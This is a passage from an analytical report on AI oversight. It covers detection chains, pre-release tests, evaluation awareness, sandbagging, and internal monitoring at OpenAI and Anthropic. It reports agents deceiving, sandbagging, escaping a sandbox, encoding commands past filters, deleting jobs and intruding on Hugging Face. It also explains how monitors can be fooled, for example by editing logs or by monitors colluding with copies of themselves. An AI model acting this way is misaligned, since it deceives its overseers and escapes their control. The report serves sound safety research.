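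The last step needs someone on duty with the authority to stop a run and a tested way to do it. Agents work at night and on weekends. OpenAI's software store broke down under the agents' activity late on 4 July, which was a Saturday and a public holiday. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires at least five people after allowing for holidays and sick leave. Even they would be too slow to stop something like the nine-second PocketOS deletion. For such cases, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend deciding on responses in advance and having software carry them out.

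### Why the chances multiply, and when they mislead

The chance of a timely catch is roughly the product of the chances at each step:

P(catch) = P(record) × P(flag) × P(confirm) × P(trace) × P(pass on) × P(act in time)

If each of the six steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Raising one step to 100% lifts that only to 59%. Delays also add up. If a flag waits 8 hours for a reviewer, tracing takes a day and the right manager is unavailable for 5 hours, the response comes after 37 hours. It is useful only if it comes within the lead time, which is the time between recognising a warning sign and the point after which damage cannot be undone.

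The multiplication is exact if each figure is the chance that a step works given that all the earlier steps worked. In practice, a company would probably test each step separately and multiply the results, which assumes that failures at different steps are independent. Barrett and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, since many of their scenarios involve several parts of the system failing together, such as an AI that acts on its own and deceives the sensor while the controller misunderstands how the AI behaves.

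Suppose that one dangerous agent in ten gains administrator rights, which let it edit its log, silence the alert and mislead the reviewer. The steps then all fail on the same agents. Each step still works 90% of the time, and so does the whole chain, which looks much better than the 53% expected if the steps failed independently.

Detection failures are more dangerous when they share a cause. If failures are unrelated, a dangerous agent that tries ten times has less than a 0.1% chance of escaping notice every time. If they share a cause, the agent with administrator rights escapes notice on every attempt. Fixing one step of the detection system doesn't stop this agent, because it still gets past the others. The agent is also likely to be among the most capable, which are the ones a company most needs to catch.

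A backup monitor also helps less if it fails for the same reasons as the first. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous cases will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same cases. A company that uses one copy of a model to monitor another should expect a combined miss rate closer to 10%.

### The requirements and their price

These failures point to seven requirements. A developer could test whether it meets each of them, for example as follows:

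| Requirement | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| Agreed definitions | Give several reviewers the same twenty cases and count how often they agree on which to report |
| Records the agent cannot alter | Have a test agent try to change its log, then compare the log with a copy kept elsewhere |
| Known coverage | Compare the number of sessions monitored with the number that the computing bills imply |
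| Measured error rates | Plant staged dangerous sessions among the real ones and count how many the monitors flag; review a random sample of ordinary sessions for false alarms |
| Monitors that do not fail for the same reasons as the agent or each other | Check whether different monitors miss the same planted cases |
| Links between separate runs | Divide a staged plot among several runs, none of which looks suspicious alone |
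| Round-the-clock staff | Start an unannounced drill on a Saturday night |

Measured error rates are the hardest to trust. If monitors catch 90 of 100 planted cases, their true sensitivity to similar cases is between about 83% and 94%, allowing for sampling error. But a capable agent that is trying to hide might use a strategy that nobody has thought of and therefore nobody has tested. The monitors' sensitivity to such an agent is probably lower than the measured figure, by an unknown amount.

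Reviewing ten million sessions a day as thoroughly as METR did in its investigation, at roughly $300 per transcript, would cost $3 billion a day. A company can therefore afford only a cheap check of most sessions and has to choose which ones to review more closely. The obvious candidates are sessions in which an agent can reach the internet, other agents or the company's own security systems.

Privacy is a more serious objection to full coverage. Sessions may contain medical questions, legal advice or trade secrets, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even after a company has disguised or aggregated it. In the worked example, employees read only 108 of ten million sessions a day, but 100 of those belong to people who did nothing wrong. That adds up to 36,500 such sessions a year. Storing sessions for longer helps investigators connect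 separate runs, but it also increases the amount of data a thief could steal.

The objection is weaker for a developer's own tests and training runs, which mostly contain the company's material rather than the public's. The Hugging Face intrusion began in such tests. Developers could reasonably start by keeping complete records of these runs and monitoring all of them, while the argument about customers' sessions continues.

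### What drug safety and aviation have

Medicine and aviation have developed their incident reporting over decades. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has called for the same kind of reporting for AI, according to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*.

Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors, and now patients, can report suspected side effects without proving that the drug caused them. Drug manufacturers must by law report serious cases. Analysts then look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. If 3% of the reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the threefold difference is a reason to investigate. Analysts can calculate this ratio without knowing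 how many people took the drug.

American aviation has a confidential system for reporting mistakes and near-misses. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent their reports to NASA rather than to the regulator that could punish them, and NASA removes the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Separate investigators handle accidents, and they have legal powers to obtain evidence and can read the flight recorders.

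AI has no equivalent of most of this. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near-misses, and the official report forms they compared require different information. Companies also have little protection when they voluntarily report problems. METR's investigators wrote that they were aware, while drafting their report, that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. An independent body that received reports in confidence would reduce that risk, though confidentiality would be hard to justify once an agent had harmed someone outside the company.

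The comparison fails in one important respect, because AI agents, unlike drugs and aircraft, can react to being watched. OpenAI's agents forged parts of their transcripts because they believed, wrongly, that the test's scoring system would read them. They were trying to fool a scorer rather than a safety monitor, but the forgeries still corrupted the record. Reports could also make later incidents harder to spot if developers train a model against the reported behavior and it learns to hide that behavior.

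Anti-doping authorities have more experience with people who adapt to tests. They keep athletes' samples for up to ten years and retest them as methods improve. New tests on samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics caught more than 100 athletes. Developers can search old transcripts in the same way. Matias and Zhang write that after the Hugging Face intrusion, developers quickly identified similar incidents that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. Although sports officials can take back a medal years later, a developer that finds an escape in an old transcript may be too late to stop the agent.

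## Why tests before release give limited warning

Developers also try to catch misbehaviour before they release a model. Researchers build a scenario that tempts the model to misbehave, run the model through it many times, and grade what it does, usually with another AI model's help. In the Log Falsification scenario, for example, the model has to record a value above a permitted limit, and the graders count how often it falsifies the log to avoid a penalty. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of runs late in its capabilities training, before any safety training. The released version did so in 0.7%.

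The idea of using such tests as an early warning system dates from *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. The paper urged developers to test models both for dangerous capabilities and for a tendency to use them harmfully.

A figure like 0.7% is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in real use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected five criticisms of tests for scheming, some of them from researchers who had run the tests. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The criticisms are:

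- Models may recognise a test, then change their behaviour or hide their abilities.
- Scenarios may be too simple, or push the model too hard, to represent real use.
- Many experiments collect anecdotes instead of testing a hypothesis.
- Tests often show what a model can do when prompted, not what it tends to do.
- Tests cannot measure how common scheming is in the real world.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues still think the test results point to genuinely concerning behaviour.

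### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

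The tests that developers actually run can be even easier for a model to spot. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify sessions from six groups of ordinary tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of every group as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

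Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI found that o3 sometimes wrote remarks like "This looks like a test of alignment", and that this reasoning affected how often it misbehaved. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which such remarks had little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models.

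A model that often recognises tests can badly distort their results. If a model would misbehave in 5% of real sessions, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers would measure a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true one. Tests can also overstate the rate of misbehaviour. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

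According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Training can increase evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. During o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that training included no alignment scenarios. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that some of the alignment training had also at least doubled evaluation awareness.

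A model's reasoning may still take tests into account after its chain of thought stops mentioning them. In Log Falsification, o3's chain of thought included reasoning about how someone might grade or watch it in 54.9% of runs late in its capabilities training, but in only 2.7% after release. Its misbehaviour also fell. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to leave this reasoning out of its chain of thought.

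Researchers can look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that all six models in the study distinguished internally between tests and real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

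### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring only if it reflects what the model can actually do.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest to see whether testers could detect models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and it used harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers. The other team spent 160 person-hours looking for the sandbagging models. It judged only one of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless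 ones.

In a second round, the testers could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that test, and the testers found the sandbagger they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a jump in performance did not prove sandbagging. The testers still judged only two of the five correctly.

The training result may matter more to a developer than the poor detection, because a developer needs to know what a model can do whether or not the model was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals. In another respect, the contest may have been too hard for the testers, because the sandbaggers had learned to underperform directly and their chains of thought contained no plans to find.

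o3 underperformed without anyone training it to. In the test where a high score might cost a model its skills, it sandbagged in 1.7% of runs late in its capabilities training and 10.8% after release. OpenAI also tried reversing the rule, so that a low score would block the model's release. Over the course of training, o3 reasoned more and more about being in a test, but only under the original rule, which gave it a reason to score badly. This comparison is a partial answer to the complaint about anecdotes, because it changes one condition and checks whether the model's reasoning changes with it.

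### Artificial scenarios

Log Falsification gives the model a goal and strongly pushes it to pursue that goal. A 95% failure rate under such pressure is weak evidence about what the model would do without it. Critics also suspect that models in these tests are role-playing the evil AI that the scenario seems to suggest.

Test builders can point to scenarios with no such push. In one, the model faces an impossible programming task, and graders check whether it falsely claims to have finished. OpenAI also looked for runs in which o3 had adopted a villainous persona and found none, although the chain of thought did not always explain why the model had misbehaved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found behaviour in real use that researchers had previously reported only from experiments.

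Scenarios can also be too short to bring out a model's worst behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post the results of one task only to Slack, the company's chat service. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and submitted them there. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

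OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of failure. The company paused access to the model and built new tests from what had gone wrong. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, though it still considers tests before release essential.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluation awareness shows how far a model's capability can differ from its propensity. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify sessions from a set of scheming tests, it identified 99.99% of them as tests. While taking those tests, it wrote unprompted about being in a test in 26.8% of sessions. For a set of cheating tests, it identified 100% of sessions when asked and wrote about being in a test in 1.2% unprompted. The unprompted figures may underestimate how often the model noticed, because it can notice a test without writing that down.

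The same gap can exist for misbehaviour. Telling a model to reach a goal at all costs may reveal whether it can scheme, which is useful for developers to know. But to predict how often it will scheme in ordinary use, testers have to give it ordinary instructions. Misbehaviour is then likely to be much rarer, so testers need many more runs to see any.

### Too few runs

If a model misbehaves in a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is

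(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If an agent misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent test runs falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n clean runs, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 clean runs, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. At ten million sessions a day, that rate would allow up to about 3,000 cases of misbehaviour a day.

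If ten of a company's ten million daily sessions were dangerous, 10,000 test runs at that rate would have about a 1% chance of including even one dangerous session. To show with 95% confidence that there is no more than one dangerous session a day, the company would need 30 million test runs without a dangerous session.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that graders notice every case and that the runs represent real use. Ten thousand runs of ten scenarios cover only ten situations, and adding more runs doesn't help if the model recognises all of them as tests.

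Testers can do better by concentrating on the riskiest sessions. Suppose an agent can do serious damage only in the 1% of sessions that give it access to sensitive systems. If the company spends all 10,000 runs on such sessions and sees no misbehaviour, the limit falls from 3,000 cases a day to 30. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as future work, but it helps only if the company knows which sessions are dangerous.

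Another approach is to extrapolate from test results. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of many prompts was to produce a bad response. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of prompts grew, so they could forecast behaviour for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. But a model that misbehaves only in situations missing from the tests would break the pattern.

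### Tests built from real usage

Williams and colleagues tried to make tests more realistic by starting from real ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. AI graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations to check their forecasts. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

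These tests were much harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The method also correctly predicted whether a problem would grow or shrink in 12 of the 13 comparable cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts were right in 7.

Its forecasts of the rates themselves were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming the rates had not changed since the previous model. The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulated and real environments, which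 better engineering could reduce.

The method is harder to use with agents, whose work depends on files, servers and accounts that constantly change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When this model could consult the original session, the code, and records of past responses, a third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

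A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also may not bring out misbehaviour that depends on a new model's abilities. Williams and colleagues therefore want developers to keep their traditional tests, which deliberately put models in rare and severe situations.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

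On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026).

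Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the OpenAI model was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Beaumont (2026) writes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, a useful quality that OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

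Astra did badly on its alignment tests, and OpenAI acted before the public could use it. This is good evidence that tests can give a usable warning. Evaluation awareness is more of a reason to doubt good results than bad ones like Astra's, because a model that recognises an alignment test has more to gain by behaving well. But one success doesn't show how often the tests fail, because a dangerous model that passed them would have been released.

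Jackson agrees with OpenAI's decision but objects that a private company made it alone. The warning was useful only because OpenAI chose to act on it, and a competitor with the same test results might have released the model.

### Models in use before release

Tests before release can also come too late, because a company may start using a model internally before running them. The model that posted its results on GitHub was in internal use at the time. The hacking test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion also put outsiders at risk. Cancelling a release does not necessarily end a model's use inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wanted model development to be safe internally too.

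OpenAI now describes checks at earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring before external release. Two months earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company went further and called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

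## How much AI companies monitor their own agents

When a company uses a model internally before testing it, the company has to monitor the model's work to learn how it behaves. People can't read millions of sessions a day, so companies use AI models to read most of them.

### How an AI monitor works

An AI monitor is usually a language model instructed to check an agent's transcript for particular behaviours, such as deceiving the user or getting round a security restriction. It writes a short assessment with a severity score. Software sends transcripts that score above a chosen threshold to a slower, more careful monitor or to a person.

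Suppose a security filter blocks a coding agent's command. The agent writes in its chain of thought that the filter only recognises plain text, then issues the same command in encoded form. To a monitor with access only to the commands, the encoded one would look like a meaningless string, but the chain of thought would reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

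The monitor may also need to see what the user asked for. If an agent writes "deleting the old jobs", a monitor that reads only the agent's output can't determine whether someone told the agent to do that. Adding the user's messages solves this, but it makes the monitor more expensive to run because there is more to read. Long sessions are another problem because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. OpenAI added monitoring of whole sessions after its long-running model posted results where it shouldn't have.

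Live monitors check an action before it takes effect and can block it. Offline monitors read transcripts afterwards, so they don't slow the agents down, and a company can rerun the monitors on old transcripts when it learns of a new kind of misbehaviour. But they run too late to stop an incident like the PocketOS deletion.

### OpenAI's figures from March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misalignment. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models, and it read everything the agent had seen and done, including the chain of thought. It worked offline, and the more serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

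The system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of coding sessions, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations, or roughly seven a day, set off alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserved for behavior such as coherent scheming.

The monitor caught agents encoding commands to get past other monitors, calling copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. Some agents tried to inject prompts, which is writing text intended to make another AI system obey it. In one case, an automated script had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent started replying with instructions, including one to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion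 than a serious attack.

OpenAI found no real examples of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. It judged that the agents were mostly too eager to finish the tasks users gave them. It said it could not confidently say how many cases the monitor had missed.

The monitor did pass one check, having flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This check is weak, because employees report only what they notice and would probably miss a well-hidden case. It is weaker still if they reported few cases. If employees had reported 20 cases (an invented number) and the monitor had flagged all 20, its true sensitivity to such cases could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. The lack of top-severity alerts is therefore good evidence against clumsy scheming in coding sessions, but much weaker evidence against careful scheming.

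### What lay outside the 99.9%

The 99.9% was a share of coding traffic. Agents also use tools during training and in tests, and OpenAI monitored those runs much less. OpenAI's accounts differ slightly on how much less. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, says the monitoring focused partly on frontier training runs but did not cover all runs that used tools. Eight days later, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion said the company had historically focused its monitoring on coding rather than research workloads. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that no chain-of-thought monitor ran on the tests that led to the intrusion.

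Suppose a company runs ten million coding sessions and five million training and test runs. If it monitors 99.9% of the coding sessions and none of the other runs, it covers about 67% of the total. The 99.9% figure would be accurate, but the unmonitored third could contain most of the danger. OpenAI, for example, deliberately ran its hacking tests without the safeguards that its customers' sessions have.

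In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning runs of models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It requires monitoring of its Astra models, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities, whenever they use tools.

OpenAI also now uses small classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each token, which is a word or part of a word. When the classifiers detect a possible problem, they pass the session to AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something, and the most serious alerts page staff who can pause the run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

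The investigators never see what the classifiers miss, and OpenAI's August announcement contains no error rates for either stage.

OpenAI tested its improved monitoring on the July incident and concluded that it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used hindsight from its investigation to make the monitor better at spotting that kind of behaviour. The result is encouraging for incidents that resemble July's, but it is weak evidence that the monitor would catch unfamiliar misbehaviour.

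By October, METR, an outside group, had estimated that OpenAI's system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of internal agent activity from GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). At ten million sessions a day, the remaining 6% to 25% would amount to between 600,000 and 2.5 million unexamined sessions daily.

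METR's estimate covers agent traffic in general and only the more powerful models, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the March figure. OpenAI's statement in August that its earlier monitoring covered "a significant majority" of internal coding use is harder to explain, because that sounds like less than 99.9%. Coverage may have fallen as usage grew, or the company may have been counting differently.

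### What Anthropic examines

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. A cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists how much of each kind of traffic the offline monitors examined:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Monitor | Share examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Agent's output only | Claude Opus 4.6 | All |
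| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Agent's output only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | Claude Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filtered out false alarms and sent about 50 sessions a week to researchers.

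A random sample of 0.2% can show how common a behaviour is, but it will probably miss a rare event. If agents misbehaved in 100 sessions in that category, the monitor would have only about an 18% chance of examining any of them.

Anthropic's monitoring missed one incident entirely. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent launched other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Nobody had logged or monitored the employee's AI use, so Anthropic learned of the agents only from the damage. It believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but it has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

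Anthropic's monitoring of its tests was also limited. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. After the summer's incidents, it built a classifier that runs during its hacking tests. If a model aggressively probes the test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also added a similar classifier to its higher-risk training environments and extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

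Searching old transcripts has been useful, though slow. Anthropic's July search of about 141,000 test runs missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained another intrusion, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's subsequent search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

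That search looked for models that had reached the internet and done something serious there, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. A month later, Anthropic followed its risk report with *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reaching data behind a paywall or access token, and using link-shortening services to get round limits on its web tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the intrusions and says they had minimal impact.

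People can also wrongly dismiss a correct alert. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, such as those that reward cheating. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' alerts as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

Outsiders have had few ways to check this account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's report, so the reviewers could assess its reasoning but could not compare its monitoring figures with the company's records. Anthropic could also veto the review, though it made no redactions. The public risk report leaves out specific weaknesses in the monitoring. This is reasonable if future models might read about them, but it makes the system harder for others to judge.

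### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the broadest outside assessment so far. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously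 tried to shut it down.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR reported that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. It also stress-tested the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in both, which the two companies say they have at least partly fixed.

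METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the public report doesn't show whose monitoring was better. This matters most for Google and Meta, because METR's finding of variable quality could apply to either, both or neither.

The companies could not veto the report, but METR admits that they had other ways to influence it. Any company could have withdrawn from the project without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether others took part and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Because METR depends on good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

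These limits probably affect the details more than the main conclusion. METR still published a finding unfavorable to the companies, that agents at leading companies could plausibly run without anyone's knowledge. The reassuring half of the conclusion deserves more caution, because it depends partly on what the companies told METR about their own safeguards.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report is also getting old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and in July OpenAI's agents coordinated for days without the company understanding what they were doing. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but on 5 December its front page listed newer work and no second report.

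### Whether chains of thought stay readable and truthful

Most of this monitoring depends on agents writing down their reasoning. They often have to do this because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. METR found that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without a chain of thought. An agent with a complicated plan would therefore have to write much of it down, though it could still take a simple action, such as deleting a file, without explaining why.

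A model might disguise its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, current reasoning models struggled to control theirs, even when told they were being monitored. Larger models had more control, which is worrying. But control declined as models reasoned for longer and after additional training, and agents on long tasks reason a lot.

The agents in the July incident were often candid. OpenAI published a passage in which one agent described attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized", then kept reasoning about the goal. A monitor could easily have caught a remark like that. However, investigators are more likely to find and publish candid passages than misleading ones, and an agent focused on a test score may not have been reasoning about a monitor at all.

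Training could make chains of thought less truthful. Rewards in reinforcement learning often come from a grader that scores the model's work. If the grader can read the chain of thought, it may give a low score to a run in which the model openly plans to cheat. The model could then learn to stop cheating, or to cheat without writing down the plan. Developers therefore try to keep chains of thought away from graders.

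OpenAI and Anthropic have both let graders see chains of thought during training by mistake, though both knew to avoid it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's study of its own case. OpenAI's evidence suggested that the mistake had not made its models harder to monitor, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. At Anthropic, the mistake affected 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced it to several misconfigurations and added technical safeguards. Another company might make the same mistake without noticing.

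A company that relies on chains of thought should therefore keep measuring how much they reveal. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose several kinds of test. In one, researchers change something in a model's prompt and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the answer. Such tests can show that a new model's chains of thought reveal less than its predecessor's, but they are less informative about a model that reasons openly in tests and guardedly elsewhere.

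Current evidence supports relying on chains of thought to catch agents that pursue a task too aggressively, which is the misbehaviour companies mostly see. However, an agent with bad intentions might still produce a chain of thought that looks harmless. OpenAI's new classifiers offer some protection against this because they use the model's internal activity rather than its words, but they can only flag problems they detect.

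### Whether a model will report on its own kind

OpenAI's use of GPT-5.4 Thinking as a monitor drew the objection that if a model were scheming, a copy of it might not report the scheming. A researcher who worked on the system agreed that collusion was a concern and that the company needed to measure it. But most of the misalignment OpenAI had seen was an obsession with completing tasks, and a monitor with that obsession would try to catch misbehaviour, since that is its task. OpenAI also ran several monitors over each session, including older models.

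This answer works for the misalignment OpenAI had found, but not for scheming, which the objection was about. Older models are less likely to share a new model's goals, but they may be too weak to interpret a more capable agent's actions. Anthropic faces the same trade-off, because its Opus monitors are weaker than Claude Mythos 5, one of the models its risk report covers. Small versions of a new model are cheap to run, but developers often train them on the larger model's output, so they may have the same faults.

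A monitor with no loyalty to its copies could also fail. In Anthropic's summer incidents, models that had been told they were in a simulation may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet, which Anthropic calls motivated reasoning. A monitor with the same training might find that explanation convincing when it reads the transcript.

In the July incident, agents running on the same model behaved differently. OpenAI says some refused to join the attack on Hugging Face and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. But one agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code went ahead after another agent told it to. An agent could try to overcome a monitor's objections in the same way, by writing instructions into its own transcript.

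Anthropic has measured how well Claude assesses its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But it is designed to detect harmful requests from users, which Claude has little reason to hide. Comparing Claude with another AI classifier also can't reveal cases that both missed.

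A more direct test would be to collect transcripts of several models misbehaving in the same way, remove the models' names, and check whether a monitor flags transcripts from its own model less often than the others. The company would have to mix these transcripts into real traffic, because a monitor that recognised the test might flag everything.

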